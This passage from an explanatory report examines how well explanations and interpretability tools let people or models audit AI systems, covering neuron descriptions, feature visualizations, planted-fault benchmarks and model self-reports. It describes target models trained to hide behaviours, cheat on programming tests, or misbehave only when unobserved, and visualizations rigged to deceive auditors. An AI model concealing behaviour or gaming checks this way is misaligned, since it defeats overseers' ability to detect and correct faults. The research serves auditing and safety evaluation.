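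Comparing items reveals the problem even without separating the flips. With explanations, the nurses and the stand-in were each right on 60 of the 80 opinion pairs. Suppose both were right on 48 and both were wrong on 8. Since the answers are yes or no, they made the same prediction on 56 pairs, or 70%. Two unrelated predictors who are each right 75% of the time would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

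κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20,

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Whether 0.20 is good enough depends on how well nurses agree with each other, so at least two nurses should predict each pair in each round. Wen and colleagues similarly checked their reward for programs against human judgements. The reward's correlation with those judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people. But the model misled people more often after training on that reward. If the triage company trains its explanations to score well with a stand-in, the earlier pilot is no longer evidence that the stand-in matches the nurses.

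### Conclusions that still need people

Safety cases often rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. Tests that use an LLM in place of people can support some claims about explanations, but not the claim that people will catch those mistakes.

| Conclusion | Who should be tested |
|---|---|
| The explanations contain information that helps a careful reader predict the assistant | Stand-ins |
| One format is more promising than another | Stand-ins for screening, then people for the leading formats |
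| Nurses can predict the assistant from its explanations | Nurses, or a stand-in that passed the pilot on the same kinds of pair |
| Nurses overrule the assistant when it is wrong | Nurses doing their normal work |
| Nurses rely on the assistant less when it is less reliable | Nurses, judged by their decisions and not only their ratings |
| Nurses can judge answers from an assistant trained on human approval | Nurses, with independent checks of the answers |

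For the last three, the testers also need to reproduce the time pressure of the job. A nurse who catches an error after ten minutes with an explanation might miss it when she has 30 seconds and other callers are waiting.

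## Testing explanations of a model's internal parts

In the triage study, nurses read an explanation and predict the assistant's answer. A single neuron rarely decides an answer, so an explanation of a part inside the model, such as "this neuron responds to mentions of chest pain", needs a different test. The predictor has to say which inputs will activate the part, or what will happen when testers change the input or the part itself. Testers with access to the network can check these predictions with software that records each unit's activation, the number that shows how strongly the unit responds to an input.

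The main human studies use image networks, and most come from one group of researchers in Tübingen, Germany.

### Which photograph activates the unit?

Researchers often explain a unit in an image network with a feature visualization, a synthetic image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Software starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. The result may look like feathers or a dog's face, and researchers take this as a sign of what the unit detects.

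*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict activations. It used a popular visualization method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017.

1. The participant studied nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The references were either all synthetic or all real photographs.
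2. Two new photographs appeared, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picked the one that seemed likely to activate the unit more, and then learned whether the choice was right.

In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance (50%). The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. People who knew image networks well did no better than people who didn't.

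The new images were also photographs, which may seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is supposed to describe how a unit behaves on natural inputs. Safety claims are likewise about the inputs users actually send.

The extreme test images are a bigger limitation. Borowski and colleagues chose them to measure how well people could do at best, and they warn that the results may not hold for images with less extreme activations.

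### Which part of the photograph matters?

Photographs can't separate features that occur together. If all nine reference photographs show dogs, the unit might be responding to eyes or to whole faces. Supporters of feature visualization argue that synthetic images solve this problem by isolating what activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this idea with a form of counterfactual simulation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy would activate the unit more. The main experiment had 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference image.

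| Reference images or rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| No references | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, or other combinations and variants | 66% to 67% |
| No person, only the rule "keep the main object visible" | 63% |
| No person, only the rule "cover the plainer area" | 63% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. People who saw them scored only about four points higher than two crude rules that use no information about the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so the workers' carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Scores varied a lot between units, and for most units they were close to chance or just above it.

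### Larger networks and less extreme images

Bigger networks might have more room to give each unit a single clear job. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) looked for this effect in nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, using the same task as Borowski and colleagues.

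With photographs as references, people were correct about 80% of the time for every network. Neither network size nor training data made units easier to predict, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. All of these networks are much smaller than current language models, so the study is evidence against an automatic benefit from scale in image networks but provides little evidence about language models.

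The results from a harder version of the task matter more to an auditor. The researchers kept the same references but drew the test images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of using the strongest and weakest images. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and came close to chance with synthetic ones. The units that people had predicted best in the easy version didn't reliably remain the best.

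Activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak, which suggests that the few images that activated a unit most strongly were not a separate group with its own cause. The test would have been unfair if they were. People had apparently learned what a unit does at its most extreme but not how it usually behaves.

### A better visualization method

Better images might help people more. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called MACO. Any image can be split into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at their average in real photographs and adjusts only the positions, which prevents the fine-grained noise that spoils many visualizations of large networks.

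Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for a version of the covered-square test and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Each remaining participant judged 57 pairs of images, covering 19 classes of object and three networks. One group saw no visualizations, one saw images from the 2017 method, and two saw MACO images, one with a mask that fades the less important areas and one without.

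The paper reports differences in log-odds, which the table converts into odds. The last column shows what each result would mean if people without visualizations were right 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Visualization | Odds of a right answer, compared with none | Accuracy, if 60% without |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | × 1.3 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | × 2.0 | 75% |
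| MACO without mask | × 2.5 | 79% |

Both MACO groups did significantly better than the group with the older images. But every unit came from the network's output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". People who see a picture that looks like a peacock know which object to look for, and the word "peacock" might have helped them as much. No group saw class names or real photographs, so the study doesn't show that MACO works better than either. It also doesn't show whether MACO helps with units in the middle of a network, which have no ready-made names.

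The placement of the squares also affected scores. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues used the 2021 study's placement, and participants without any visualization were right 83% of the time because one square often covered only background. They then moved that square onto an object so that visualizations had more room to improve scores. Scores from the new placement can't be compared with the 67% from 2021.

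### Language models that describe neurons

Testing people on every unit is expensive. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced human participants with software that picks whichever test image looks most like one of the references. The software is a weak substitute for people. Even in a network's early layers, where it matched their choices best, it scored 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

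For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole process.

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on each word, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

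OpenAI researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the company's 2019 model. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly.

Even a high score can mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the score comes from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones.

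Suppose a neuron in the triage assistant gets the description "mentions of chest pain". The five excerpts that activate it most all come from people with chest pain who think they are having a heart attack, with activations of 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8. The five random excerpts are about cooking and football, with activations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If GPT-4 predicts 10 for the first five and 0 for the rest, the score is 0.99. The description "the user thinks the problem is serious" leads to the same predictions and gets the same score.

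The testers then choose 100 messages that separate the two descriptions.

| Complaint | User's opinion | Messages | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Serious | 20 | 20 |
| Chest pain | Minor | 30 | 6 |
| Something else | Serious | 20 | 14 |
| Something else | Minor | 30 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. (Chen, Zhong and colleagues define precision differently for self-explanations.) For "chest pain", precision is 26/50, or 0.52, and recall is 26/40, or 0.65. For "the user thinks the problem is serious", both are 34/40, or 0.85. A developer who relied on the score of 0.99 could present this neuron as evidence that the assistant attends to symptoms, when the neuron mostly tracks the user's opinion.

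Random excerpts would seldom reveal the mistake. If a share q of all excerpts would expose it, the chance that five random ones include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)⁵.

For q = 0.001, that is about 0.5%.

Real descriptions have the same problem. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 and found that precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (correlation −0.1).

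Bills and colleagues took a score of 0.8 to mean only that a description covers most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, so a faint response weighs as much as a strong one. A higher threshold might change both figures. But a description that holds only for the strongest activations can't support a safety claim about ordinary messages.

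### From neurons to features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which may be why short descriptions fit them badly. Researchers therefore often describe features instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are one tool for finding features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extends automated description to millions of them.

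Explanations of a model's internal parts have the same scoring problem. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision. "*Stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. EleutherAI notes that the correlation score favours recall, so it tends to overrate descriptions that are too broad.

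Klindt and colleagues found that groups of neurons in an image network could be easier to interpret than single neurons. Directions found by a simple clustering method scored higher on their index of interpretability than individual neurons, and slightly higher than directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the index measures the visual similarity of the five images that activate a feature most strongly, so it too leaves out images that activate the feature less strongly.

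The refusal feature that Lee and colleagues cited against sparse autoencoders in 2026 is a single case, and Huang and colleagues' error rates are for neurons in an old model, so neither gives a general error rate for features. A developer who cites a feature in a safety claim should measure the feature's precision and recall on the kind of text the claim covers.

### Different units with the same visualization

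Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make feature visualizations display almost anything. In one network, they added a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut. A small classifier inside the network sends the unit a feather signal when it detects a photograph and a doughnut signal when it detects a synthetic image. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

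The trick works only if the auditor uses the visualization method the developer expected. Running the network on photographs of feathers and doughnuts would expose the trick. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a mismatch in an unaltered network. Through roughly the first two-thirds of its layers, real cat photographs produced activity about as similar to that from pizza or aeroplane photographs as to that from the synthetic image for "cat".

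They then asked whether a perfect visualization could ever guarantee correct predictions. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on input x. At best, the viewer learns which input gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and the two values, f_max and f_min. Someone who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other way of reading the images can guarantee anything better. Whatever rule the viewer follows, some unit of the same general type has exactly the same visualizations, and on that unit the rule's largest error is at least

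(f_max − f_min) / 2.

For example, two units might each take one input between 0 and 1. The first unit's activation stays near 0 until the input reaches 0.9, then rises sharply to 1. The second's rises almost immediately and stays near 1. Both have their lowest activation at 0 and their highest at 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at 0.5 the first is nearly inactive and the second is almost fully active, so a viewer who interprets the first correctly from its visualization will misinterpret the second.

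The table shows when a viewer can reliably tell whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is the easiest prediction that Geirhos and colleagues consider.

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Reliable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| Its activation is a monotonic function of the input | No |
| Its activation is a convex function of the input | No |
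| Its activation can't change faster than a known limit | Only if the limit is low enough |
| It computes a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No |
| Its activation is a straight-line function of a single input | Yes |
| Its activation never changes | Yes |

The weighted sum seems the most surprising failure, and the triage case shows how it happens. Suppose a neuron's activation is

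w₁ × (severity of symptoms) + w₂ × (user's alarm),

where both inputs run from 0 to 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The strongest message always combines severe symptoms with great alarm, and the weakest has neither. These two messages are the same whether w₁ is 0.9 or 0.1, so they can't show whether the neuron tracks symptoms or opinions. One further test can. A message with severe symptoms from a completely calm user gives an activation of exactly w₁, and the testers can then predict every other case. This works only because they know the neuron computes a weighted sum, which they would rarely know about a neuron deep in a real model.

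The proof is about guarantees, so it doesn't contradict Borowski and colleagues' 82%. Visualizations may work well for most units in trained networks, but a viewer can't learn that from the visualizations themselves. Testing a reading on a random sample of ordinary inputs would estimate how often it is right on such inputs, without assuming anything about the unit's form. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation.

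### From one part to the model's answer

Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron does not show what the activation does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences. A network may also contain information that it never uses for the task in question.

Huang and colleagues tested this by transplanting activations. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, testers start with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They then run the model on a second prompt with a different word in place of the year, record the neuron's activation, and insert that value while the model processes the first prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to match the second prompt. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the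 neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied.

This doesn't prove that the neurons do nothing. If many neurons contribute to the same behavior, changing one may have no visible effect. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained small classifiers to detect a described concept from the activity of 16 neurons at a time, and scored them on a combined measure of precision and recall. Classifiers using neurons whose descriptions fitted the concept scored 0.73, while those using randomly chosen neurons scored 0.69. Information about a concept seems to be spread across many neurons rather than concentrated in those whose descriptions fit it.

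The triage testers can connect their neuron to the assistant's answers in four steps.

1. Take pairs of messages that differ only in the user's opinion, and count how often the answer flips.
2. Keep the first message's text, insert the neuron's activation from the second, and count the flips again.
3. Repeat with randomly chosen neurons as a control.
4. Compare all three counts with how often the answer changes when they resend the same message.

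In the earlier example, changing the opinion flipped 20 of 80 answers. If transplanting this one neuron's activation flips 18 of the same 20 and random neurons flip almost none, the neuron probably carries most of the opinion's influence on those messages. If it flips only two, most of the influence passes through other parts of the model. Auditors who use tools that read activations need to know which is true, because in the second case a tool that monitors this neuron would miss most of the problem. A developer who cites the neuron in a claim about the model's internal state would miss it too.

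Neither result would overcome the evidence against the company's claim from the 20 flips in the first step. A neuron that responds only to symptoms would also add little support for the claim, however accurately people could predict its activity, because the user's opinion could still affect the answer through any of the neurons that nobody has described.

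## Testing whether explanations help find faults

Swapping opinions exposed the triage assistant's fault only because the testers already suspected that opinions mattered. Developers also offer explanations as a way to find faults that nobody suspects. To test this, researchers need a fault that they know about and the auditors don't, so they usually plant one.

### Detection and false alarms

A planted-fault study goes as follows.

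1. Train some copies of a model to have a fault, keep other copies clean, and check that the faulty ones really misbehave.
2. Randomly assign auditors to two groups. Both get the same time and the same access to the model, but only one group gets the explanations.
3. Don't tell the auditors what the fault is or which copies have it.
4. Ask them whether each copy is faulty and, if so, what is wrong with it.
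5. Compare the groups' detection rates (the share of faulty copies they flag) and false-alarm rates (the share of clean copies they flag).

Suppose the triage company trains copies of its assistant to answer "no" more often when users mention that they live alone. Each group of auditors examines 40 of these copies and 40 without this fault.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
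| Faulty copies flagged | 16 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Clean copies flagged | 4 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

The detection rate rises from 40% to 65%, but the false-alarm rate also rises by 25 points. The explanations made the auditors more suspicious without making them better at telling faulty copies from clean ones. A company that tested only faulty copies would see only the higher detection rate and could report it as a success.

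For a safety claim, the important question is how often a model is faulty although auditors have cleared it. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and π the share of all models that have the fault, the share of cleared models that are faulty is

π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

If one assistant in five had the fault, 14% of the assistants that auditors cleared without explanations would be faulty, compared with 12% of those they cleared with explanations. The explanations would add very little reassurance, and the auditors would reject many more good assistants.

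### People looking for faults with heat-maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-recognition software. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heat-maps from one of three methods. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

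One model had no fault. Another had learned to rely on the background instead of the dog, and a third had trained on wrong labels. The researchers also tested a model with a randomly reset top layer, and tested a model on dog breeds it had never learned. The table gives the median ratings they report.

| Model | Raw gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
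| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The same was true of the reset model and the unfamiliar breeds. Few people gave the heat-maps as their reason.

The model that relied on the background is the best test of the heat-maps, and its ratings were the most mixed. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was the same as for the model with no fault. With every method, most participants said the heat-map hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but some of them still recommended the model.

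The heat-maps themselves were probably not the problem. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. They compared heat-maps from 15 methods with the heat-map expected from a network that relies on the background, using a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

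That result depends partly on the answer key, which accounted for how each method highlights a bare background. With a simpler key that gave the whole background equal weight, two methods scored below 0.08, the same two that had done best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

Heat-maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. For each mislabelled training picture, the researchers compared heat-maps from two networks, one that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so an auditor would struggle to tell the two heat-maps apart.

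The study compares three kinds of heat-map with one another but has no group that saw only the predictions, so it can't show whether the heat-maps helped or hurt. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like, and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task. On such a task, people might well use explanations more, but that isn't necessarily safer. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had little other information to judge by, and they trusted explanations that hid the fault.

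### Suspected and unsuspected faults

A fault is much easier to find when the auditor already suspects it. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model relies on image backgrounds knows where to look on the heat-map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports that explanations have often worked for misleading cues that people already knew about or suspected, but seem to work less well for unexpected ones. The paper criticises the 2020 tests for assuming that the cue was already known.

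This weakens the practical case for explanations. The triage testers would need them most to find an influence that nobody suspects, such as a mention of living alone, but the evidence that explanations help is weakest for such influences. A planted-fault study that tells participants what kind of fault to look for therefore tests the less important use.

Researchers can also plant a trigger, an input feature that makes the model misbehave only when it is present. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used planted triggers in image networks and tested knowledge workers. The test is demanding because a model with a trigger can look normal on every ordinary input. Participants have to work out the trigger from the explanation, and the researchers know the right answer.

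### A language model as the auditor

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so studies with human auditors are hard to run at scale. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the auditor instead. Its 56 target models were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four differently trained copies for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and deferring to users who are wrong, which is very close to the fault in the triage case. Asking the models about their behaviour rarely revealed it.

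The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

The tools fell into three classes. Black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the target or samples its text, without access to its internals. White-box tools read or alter the target's internal activity. Scaffolded black-box tools have another language model write many varied inputs, run them all and return the results.

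| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and a black-box sampling tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and a scaffolded version of the same tools | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and a set of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a white-box tool meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools tested the target's behaviour more widely rather than explaining it. White-box tools helped mainly on the easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had weaker concealment and had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with the same concealment that had learned from demonstrations, the rise was less than one percentage point. On targets with stronger concealment, the average success rate with these tools was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower than with chat alone.

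White-box tools helped much more on some targets than on average. One of the easier targets had a planted scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A developer could truthfully present this case as proof that white-box tools work, so auditors should ask for the results on all targets.

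### Evidence that the investigator couldn't use

Tools that revealed relevant evidence often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

The investigator left one of the sampling tools unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The scaffolded version of that tool reliably exposed certain behaviours, but the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs with the ordinary version.

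Tools could also distract the investigator. When it read summaries of the ready-made conversations, it questioned the target only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which almost never came up otherwise. Whether the summaries helped depended on the behaviour. With them, the investigator found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60.

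Finally, the investigator sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The test summaries described this directly, but the investigator still mistook it for sycophancy.

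These are failures of a small language model, and a person or a stronger model might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, and they expect the gap to narrow as models improve. But people failed in similar ways in the human studies. For example, some participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study saw that the heat-map was wrong and still recommended the model. A developer who shows that an explanation contains the evidence still needs to show that auditors find it and act on it.

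### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench's success rates are detection rates. The investigator knew that every target had a planted behaviour and had to work out which one, so the rates don't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. Someone who knew the 14 behaviours could list any ten and be right 71% of the time without examining a model, a higher success rate than the best tool achieved. The investigator didn't have the list, but future auditors may, since the benchmark is public. A good control would have the investigator guess without access to the target.

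Some of these tools can produce false alarms. The tool meant to increase honesty often made targets report misbehaviour they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original Llama model also has quirks. If an investigator finds one, the scoring counts it as a wrong guess, although a real auditor would want to know about it.

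A model's confession is poor evidence of a fault if models without the fault also confess. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models that each misbehaved only when the instructions implied that nobody was checking, and five controls that always behaved well. They tried ten ways of pressing each model to reveal its behaviour and collected 100 responses for each. The faulty models and the controls confessed at indistinguishable rates. An auditor who tested only the faulty models might have counted every confession as a detection.

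### Faults that nobody planted

Another approach is to look for odd behaviour that a model already has and establish its cause by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues automated this in a method called CHIVE.

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a language model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
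3. Have an investigating model edit the prompt, collect new responses and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs 10 to 15 of these experiments for each behaviour.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the investigator's account of the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of working through the arithmetic.

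The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and left out claims in between. With 30 responses to each version, chance alone would very rarely produce a change of 50 points. The false claims were also plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

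A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also call a tool up to five times to read the target's internal activity. The tool was an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activity at each word.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

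| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Opus's difference from the baseline stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the researchers varied the number of tool calls or words per call. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, without success.

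### Why the tools didn't help

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no verdict on 8% to 16% of claims, but the corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. Most changes were towards predicting that the edit wouldn't change the behaviour. With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The invented nurses in the triage study showed the same pattern when they read explanations that cited only symptoms.

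The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found the causal link stated explicitly for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they gave some information, but nearly all of it was already apparent from the conversation.

Tool outputs could also suggest a wrong cause. In one conversation, a user asked, without naming a channel, about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

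Karvonen and colleagues give several possible reasons why these tools do better on planted faults than on natural behaviours. Planting a fault often leaves traces that don't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that is active inside the model although nobody has mentioned it, and an auditor can look for these. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The activity at each word may also not contain the causal link, in which case tools would need to examine the network's weights or circuits. Or the link may be there, but current tools don't reveal it or the predictor doesn't use them well.

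The researchers didn't let the predictor edit the prompt or alter the model's internal activity, because it would then be running the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. This restriction makes the comparison fair, but it excludes methods such as transplanting a neuron's activation, so the study gives no evidence against them. It also leaves the best achievable score unknown, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

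The claims may also favour a predictor that sees only the conversation. A language model proposed every cause and tested it with prompt edits, so the set contains only causes that a language model would think of. An activation-reading tool might help more with stranger causes. But Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In each case, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. A striking example of a tool's findings is weak evidence for the tool unless someone has checked what auditors would have guessed without it.

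### Asking the model itself

The triage company could also ask its assistant directly whether the user's opinion had changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested this kind of question on posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The user added an opinion, and the model's answer matched it. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. They already knew whether it would have, because they had run the model with and without the opinion. For each model, the opinion had changed the answer in 150 cases and had not changed it in another 150.

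The researchers had trained the models to predict the results of CHIVE's prompt edits, but not to answer questions like these. They also gave the same conversations and questions to Claude Opus 4.8.

| Who answered | Influence detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
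| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model always answered yes and the larger one always answered no, so neither answer was informative. A company could have claimed a perfect result by reporting only the smaller model's detection rate. Training helped the smaller model a lot, but the larger one still missed 89% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its answer, so its denials would be almost no evidence for the triage company's claim.

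The smaller model could have done well either by learning to observe its own workings or by learning patterns that another model could learn from the same data. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data about Qwen, and then trained both on identical data about Llama. A model with privileged access to its own workings should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither did. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for models' own explanations, but in a different test and without this kind of training.

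An earlier study did find privileged access with the same two models, using planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or models may need more data in a broad setting because they have to learn the target's general habits before any private knowledge can help. For now, a developer shouldn't assume that a model's self-report contains anything a well-trained outsider couldn't supply.

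### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Auditors care about faults that arise in ordinary training, and planted ones may be much easier or harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. Some models learned the quirk in extra training at the end, while others learned it during one of the original training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The researchers trained another 96 models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk.

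A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find with any tool. The researchers therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also excluded a few models from the main comparison because a language model could guess those models' quirks from their ordinary outputs.

The method of planting the quirk still made a large difference. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in models trained on another model's outputs and 10.8% in models where the quirk was worked into an original training stage. Rankings of the training methods often changed with the quirk, the base model or the tool. Even new training data for the same quirk could change the results, though shuffling the data made little difference.

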